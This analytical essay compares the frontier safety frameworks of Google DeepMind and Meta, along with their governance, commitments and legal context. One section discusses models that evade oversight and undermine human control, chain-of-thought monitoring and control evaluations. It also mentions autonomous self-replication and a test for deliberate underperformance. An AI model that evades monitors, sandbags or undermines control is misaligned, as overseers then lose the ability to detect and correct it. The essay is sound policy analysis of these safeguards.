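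DeepMind moved part of the way towards SL3 in version 3.1. Its new Security Level 2+ builds on SL2 by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These are largely the attackers that define RAND's SL3. The added measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, and round-the-clock incident response. DeepMind still reserves some protections for SL3, such as preventing any one person from reaching the weights alone. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts the new standard among the version's main improvements but notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment.

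### AI systems that undermine human control

Mowshowitz was happiest about the section on deceptive alignment, which he had not seen in any similar document. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind takes no position on how likely an AI system is to deliberately undermine human control, but prepares for the possibility with two levels of "instrumental reasoning".

A model reaches the first level when it is good enough at understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight that DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. DeepMind's safeguard for this level is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. A model reaches the second level when DeepMind cannot rule out the danger even with monitoring, and for that level DeepMind offers only "future work".

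DeepMind expects to support this with one of two safety cases, arguing either that the model cannot substantially undermine control or that monitoring would catch it if it tried. To test the second claim, DeepMind would use "control evaluations", in which a red team checks whether the safeguards hold. The model has reached the second level when neither case works any longer.

Mowshowitz doubted that monitoring alone would be enough for long. He wanted it as a backup within several layers of defence, and he feared that relying on it could teach a model to avoid detection. Google DeepMind partly agreed, saying in its announcement that it did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient if models became much better at this kind of reasoning. They disagreed about the first level, where the framework calls monitoring "an effective mitigation". By version 3.0, DeepMind called it only "one possible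 mitigation".

Mowshowitz accepted "future work" as an honest answer to a hard problem, provided that DeepMind committed to halting if a model reached the second level before the company had a solution. Version 2.0 does not make that commitment, saying only that a response plan "may involve" a hold when the available mitigations may not be sufficient. Version 3.0 moves further from it by labelling the whole section "illustrative only" and setting no criteria for when the risk would be acceptable.

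In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged this risk with the risk from automated AI research. It dropped the second instrumental reasoning level and kept the first almost word for word, but as a Tracked Capability Level (TCL). DeepMind now periodically assesses the risk from any model that reaches the TCL, and must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. This is more definite than anything in version 3.0, but the requirement does not apply to further development, so it is not the halt Mowshowitz asked for.

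A drawback of the merger is that a model that was very good at avoiding oversight but poor at AI research would remain at the lower level, because DeepMind expects misalignment to reach a severe scale at the AI research CCLs. DeepMind may also accept a model because it seems very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, whereas under version 2.0 the safety case was supposed to hold even if the model was trying to undermine control. Mowshowitz objected in 2024 to treating misalignment as a particular fault that might occur, since he regards it as the default. The new exemption is open to the same objection.

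### Autonomy and persuasion

Version 1.0 had a CCL for autonomy, which a model reached if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. DeepMind removed it in version 2.0, explaining in a footnote that the section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk. DeepMind thought SL2 and ordinary deployment safeguards would be enough to address misuse of such a model.

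Mowshowitz would have kept at least a test for this ability, so that the company knew when a model had it and could think hard about the implications. The two sections cover different risks, since a model could spread across rented servers on a criminal's instructions without deceiving the person running it. DeepMind had written in version 1.0 that such activity might be "especially difficult to constrain". In the footnote, it attributes its change of view to its threat models but doesn't describe them. Neither later version restores the level.

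In 2024, Mowshowitz asked for persuasion to be included. One reader replied that it was a lower priority than AI research, autonomy or hacking, which seemed much more likely to enable extreme harm. But DeepMind added a harmful manipulation level in version 3.0. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

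DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory. It first recommended SL2 security, then raised this to SL2+ in version 3.1. It sees less need for costly security here because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other threats and society has ways to defend itself.

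## Whether the documents bind the companies

Mowshowitz thinks a safety framework helps only if it rules out some of a company's options before the company is under pressure to release a model. If the framework lets staff reconsider what is in the company's interests at that point, he thinks they will do what they would have done without it.

Mowshowitz aims this criticism mainly at Meta. He doesn't expect Meta to release an obviously catastrophic model, because he doesn't think the people there are suicidal or want to go bankrupt, but a company doesn't need a framework to avoid such an obvious mistake.

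### Weighing the benefits

In its 2025 framework, Meta says it will consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below its Critical rating, and it admits that judging benefits is partly subjective. Mowshowitz accepts that risks and benefits have to be weighed, and he doesn't think the right amount of catastrophic risk is zero. He objects that Meta gives no rule for the weighing, so enough expected benefit could justify almost anything.

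Meta's text limits the weighing of benefits against risks more than Mowshowitz suggests. Critical models are exempt from it, Moderate ones carry little risk, and Meta separately promises not to release High ones. His objection is strongest at the line between High and Moderate, which determines whether Meta may release a model. The benefits could still affect where Meta draws that line, because the senior managers who decide whether uplift is "significant" have no numerical threshold to apply and know what a release would be worth to the company.

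### Changing the rules

A company can also get around a rule by rewriting it. Meta says it may add, remove or alter catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, and may change how it prepares models for testing. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company trying to bind itself would set a procedure for changing its framework, at least for changes that make it more permissive. Meta has not set one, and it can revise the framework while assessing a model that appears to be Critical, by adding scenarios and rating the model again.

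The same complaint applies to DeepMind, although Mowshowitz didn't make it. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind says it may change its approach as it learns more and will publish substantive revisions "as appropriate". It doesn't say who has to approve a revision, and it makes loosening a rule no harder than tightening one. Mowshowitz praised the company for publishing its revisions, which lets outsiders compare one version with the next.

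Version 3.1 is somewhat stricter. Google DeepMind now promises to review both the framework and its own adherence to it at least once a year, and internal governance bodies review any new version. Loosening a rule still needs no special approval. Google DeepMind gave this version less publicity than earlier ones, announcing it in a note added to the post about version 3.0. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that it had no press release of its own.

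### Promises to stop

Meta says it "will stop development" of a Critical model whose risk it cannot mitigate, while DeepMind says its response plan "may involve" a hold.

| | Meta, February 2025 | DeepMind, February 2025 | DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | Will stop if a model is Critical and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | A response plan may involve a hold | No explicit mention of a hold, but further development requires adequate security |
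| Releasing a model | Will not release a High model externally | General release only after a governance body approves the safety case | External release only after a governance function accepts the remaining risk |
| Changing the framework | Expects updates, with no approval procedure | Periodic review, with no approval procedure | Review at least once a year, with internal bodies reviewing changes |

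DeepMind has been cautious about making promises since version 1.0. The critique *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* pointed out that the company often wrote "aim" but never "commit". Version 2.0 is firmer about releases, but DeepMind still only "intends" to test its models regularly.

Meta words its commitments more firmly than DeepMind, but its promise to stop development applies only to a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe scenario. That promise changes little if hardly any model could trigger it. DeepMind makes a weaker promise about capability levels that a model could reach sooner. It is hard to say which company has given up more freedom to continue development.

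In version 3.1, DeepMind dropped the sentence about a hold. It now lists the conditions under which it will consider a model's risk acceptable. For a model that has reached a CCL, one condition for further development is that the weights are secure enough. This implies that work should stop if they aren't, though DeepMind doesn't say so.

### "Commercially practicable" and the behaviour of rivals

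A commenter on Mowshowitz's review on the forum LessWrong pointed out two more disclaimers. The first is in Meta's rules for Critical models, where Meta says it will protect such models from hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The commenter thought this reduced the promise to doing what suits Meta, and joked that on such terms a company might as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asks.

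The phrase covers less than that comparison suggests, because it qualifies only the protections against theft. Meta's promises to stop development and to limit access to a few experts have no commercial exception. Oddly, Meta attaches the phrase to Critical models, its most dangerous category, but promises security for High models without qualification. Halting work on a Critical model would achieve little if someone stole the weights and continued the work.

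The reader's second example was DeepMind's statement that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. Mowshowitz had liked the passage containing this statement. He compared AI safety to a stag hunt, a game theory situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone can end up worse off. He thought DeepMind was right to tell the industry that everyone needed to take these precautions.

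It makes sense for companies to act together to protect model weights, but DeepMind's exemption covers all "the protocols described in this Framework", including the tests. A company learns whether its own model is dangerous by testing it, whatever its rivals do. DeepMind also didn't specify how many rivals, or which ones, would have to decline to follow the protocols before it could do the same.

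Another reader, commenting on the blog itself, thought the documents came from groups with little power inside their companies. The reader argued that if the leaders of Meta and Google really meant to slow down for safety, they would be lobbying for rivals to adopt the same principles.

DeepMind removed the exemption from version 3.1, but it may still judge the security of a model's weights adequate if that security matches or exceeds what other developers give models of similar capability. This applies even to a model that can fully automate AI research, for which DeepMind recommends RAND's security level 4. If the only comparable model had level 2 protection, DeepMind could in principle decide that level 2 was enough. If two companies both used this rule, each could cite the other's weak security to justify its own.

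The companies that Mowshowitz ranked higher have also made their promises more conditional. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions that DeepMind's version 2.0 lacked, such as publicly acknowledging the change and keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones might end up in the lead.

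### The case for leaving room

Both companies can fairly say they are writing rules for a science that barely exists. Meta gives this as its reason for not setting figures, and DeepMind calls version 2.0 exploratory. A rule written too early might stop harmless work or tie a company to a safeguard that no longer helps. Companies that expect to be held to every sentence may also promise less.

Uncertainty about the science is a good reason to let a company revise its framework, but a weaker one for letting it do so in any direction without explanation. A company could tighten its rules freely and require a public justification, or approval from outside the development team, before loosening them. It could also separate its promises from its expectations, as the critique of version 1.0 had suggested. Readers would then know which statements they could hold it to. Neither company did this in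 February 2025.

### Who makes the decisions

Mowshowitz was wrong to write that Meta had no section on governance, since the second section of Meta's framework is titled "Governance & transparency". It describes a three-stage process in which Meta plans a model, evaluates it and adds safeguards, and then decides whether to release it. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, joined by a multidisciplinary team "as needed", and a leadership team makes the decision.

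But the section leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it. Meta doesn't name the leadership team or say who sits on it. Findings "might prompt discussions" in a central review process, but Meta doesn't say which findings must go there or how an employee could force a review. Meta says the leadership team will ask for more information, require improvements or approve the release, but doesn't list refusal as an option. This may be careless drafting, since the rules for High and Critical models do require Meta to refuse in some cases.

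DeepMind names three internal bodies in version 2.0: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate" bodies such as these must approve the response plan. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company implements the framework. Mowshowitz called this a start and wanted a more formal process. DeepMind doesn't say who belongs to the councils or what happens if they disagree.

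DeepMind says only that it aims to share information with governments when a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If it considers its safeguards sufficient, governments may hear nothing under this provision. Mowshowitz gave the company too much credit when he understood it to be planning to tell governments about a dangerous model even if it had since dealt with the danger. Version 3.1 keeps the same condition for sharing information.

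The governance section of version 3.1 doesn't name a council. DeepMind says it has a comprehensive internal structure with clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures, but doesn't describe any of this. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin. DeepMind has added detail about the decisions to be made, but an outsider can now learn less about who makes them than in February 2025.

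Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Centre argued that frameworks also need risk governance, meaning arrangements that make sure a company does what it has written, and proposed a minimum version for companies to start with. Mowshowitz agreed that procedures for escalating concerns and clear decisions on whether to proceed were two of the most valuable and easiest measures. He thought the Centre should have put more emphasis on company culture, since he doesn't trust any framework without a good culture behind it. In February 2025, Meta and Google DeepMind both had at least a decision point before release, but neither described how a concern would reach the people making that decision.

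### The spirit of the documents

Because Mowshowitz emphasizes culture, he cares a lot about whether a company follows the spirit of its framework. He doesn't think anyone designed these frameworks to restrain a company looking for loopholes, and he isn't sure anyone could. He wrote that even if Meta had a real framework, he wouldn't expect the company to follow its spirit.

This is partly right, because judgments about "significant" uplift or "acceptable" risk will always leave room for motivated reasoning. But the wording still matters, because a specific promise gives employees something to cite when they argue with management and lets outsiders see when a company has broken it. Meta had no track record under a framework in February 2025, so Mowshowitz's prediction rested on his opinion of the company.

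A commenter on Mowshowitz's later post about Google's safety plan was equally doubtful about Google, suspecting that the company would ignore a published plan, amend it or find a loophole if it ever got in the way of building more capable models.

The first test of Google's version 2.0 came within weeks, when the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was forthcoming, but a week later Google still hadn't published any. The card it eventually published was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that its information on safety testing was "meager".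 Google denied breaking its commitments and said a fuller report would follow when it released the final version of the model.

This was a poor start, but not a clear breach of the framework. In version 2.0, DeepMind didn't promise to publish its test results, and it required an approved safety case only for general release of a model that had reached a misuse CCL. Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none. Still, much can depend on what a company counts as a final release. DeepMind has since left less room for interpretation by tying its tests to a model's first external deployment.

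Google's reporting has improved since then. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on the framework tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers each of the framework's risk areas. It includes testing by outsiders and a check on whether the model had recognised biological and chemical tests or deliberately underperformed on them. Google found that the model was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

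Google also limited Argon at first to vetted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. On 30 September 2026, it said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, it made the model generally available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same day, it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post on its approach to the model's safety and security.

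The restriction is some evidence against the view that Google would never let safety delay a product. But a 13-day delay is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, and Google, which sells security services, also had a commercial reason to give defenders a head start. A harder test would be whether Google delays a release when the safeguards aren't ready and a rival is about to release a similar model.

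Meta's conduct since 2025 is harder to interpret. Keeping Muse Spark closed was the cautious choice, but Meta may have had commercial reasons for it, so the decision doesn't show whether Mowshowitz's distrust is justified.

### How other assessors scored the frameworks

Other assessors have found the same vagueness across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or check afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

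Even a company that copied the best of its competitors would score only 54%, so a low score does not prove negligence. The gap between that figure and the typical company's 18% is more informative, because the typical company could triple its score using only measures that at least one competitor has already adopted. The study assessed what companies had written, so a company with a careful culture but a vague document would score badly.

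MIRI objected in 2025 that none of the frameworks it examined stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or included a plan to put numbers on its estimates. It compared AI development to crossing a minefield, and said most companies had tried to avoid the mines they could detect, but had done less to improve their detectors and made almost no allowance for mines they couldn't detect. The first objection still applies to version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework. The company repeatedly promises to bring risk to an "acceptable" level and lists what it will consider, but doesn't say what level is acceptable.

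### What the law now requires

When Mowshowitz wrote his review, the promises in both frameworks were voluntary. The California law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must review it every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

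The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, define in advance which risks they will accept, and give the framework to the EU's AI Office. Google signed the code in 2025 and Meta declined, although the Act applies to both. The yearly review in version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework closely resembles one that the code requires.

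SB 53 adds some of the outside pressure that Mowshowitz found missing. For example, it requires a company to explain publicly any loosening of its rules. But it lets companies write most of the rules themselves, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. A plan that "may involve" a hold is much harder to breach than a promise that the company "will stop development."
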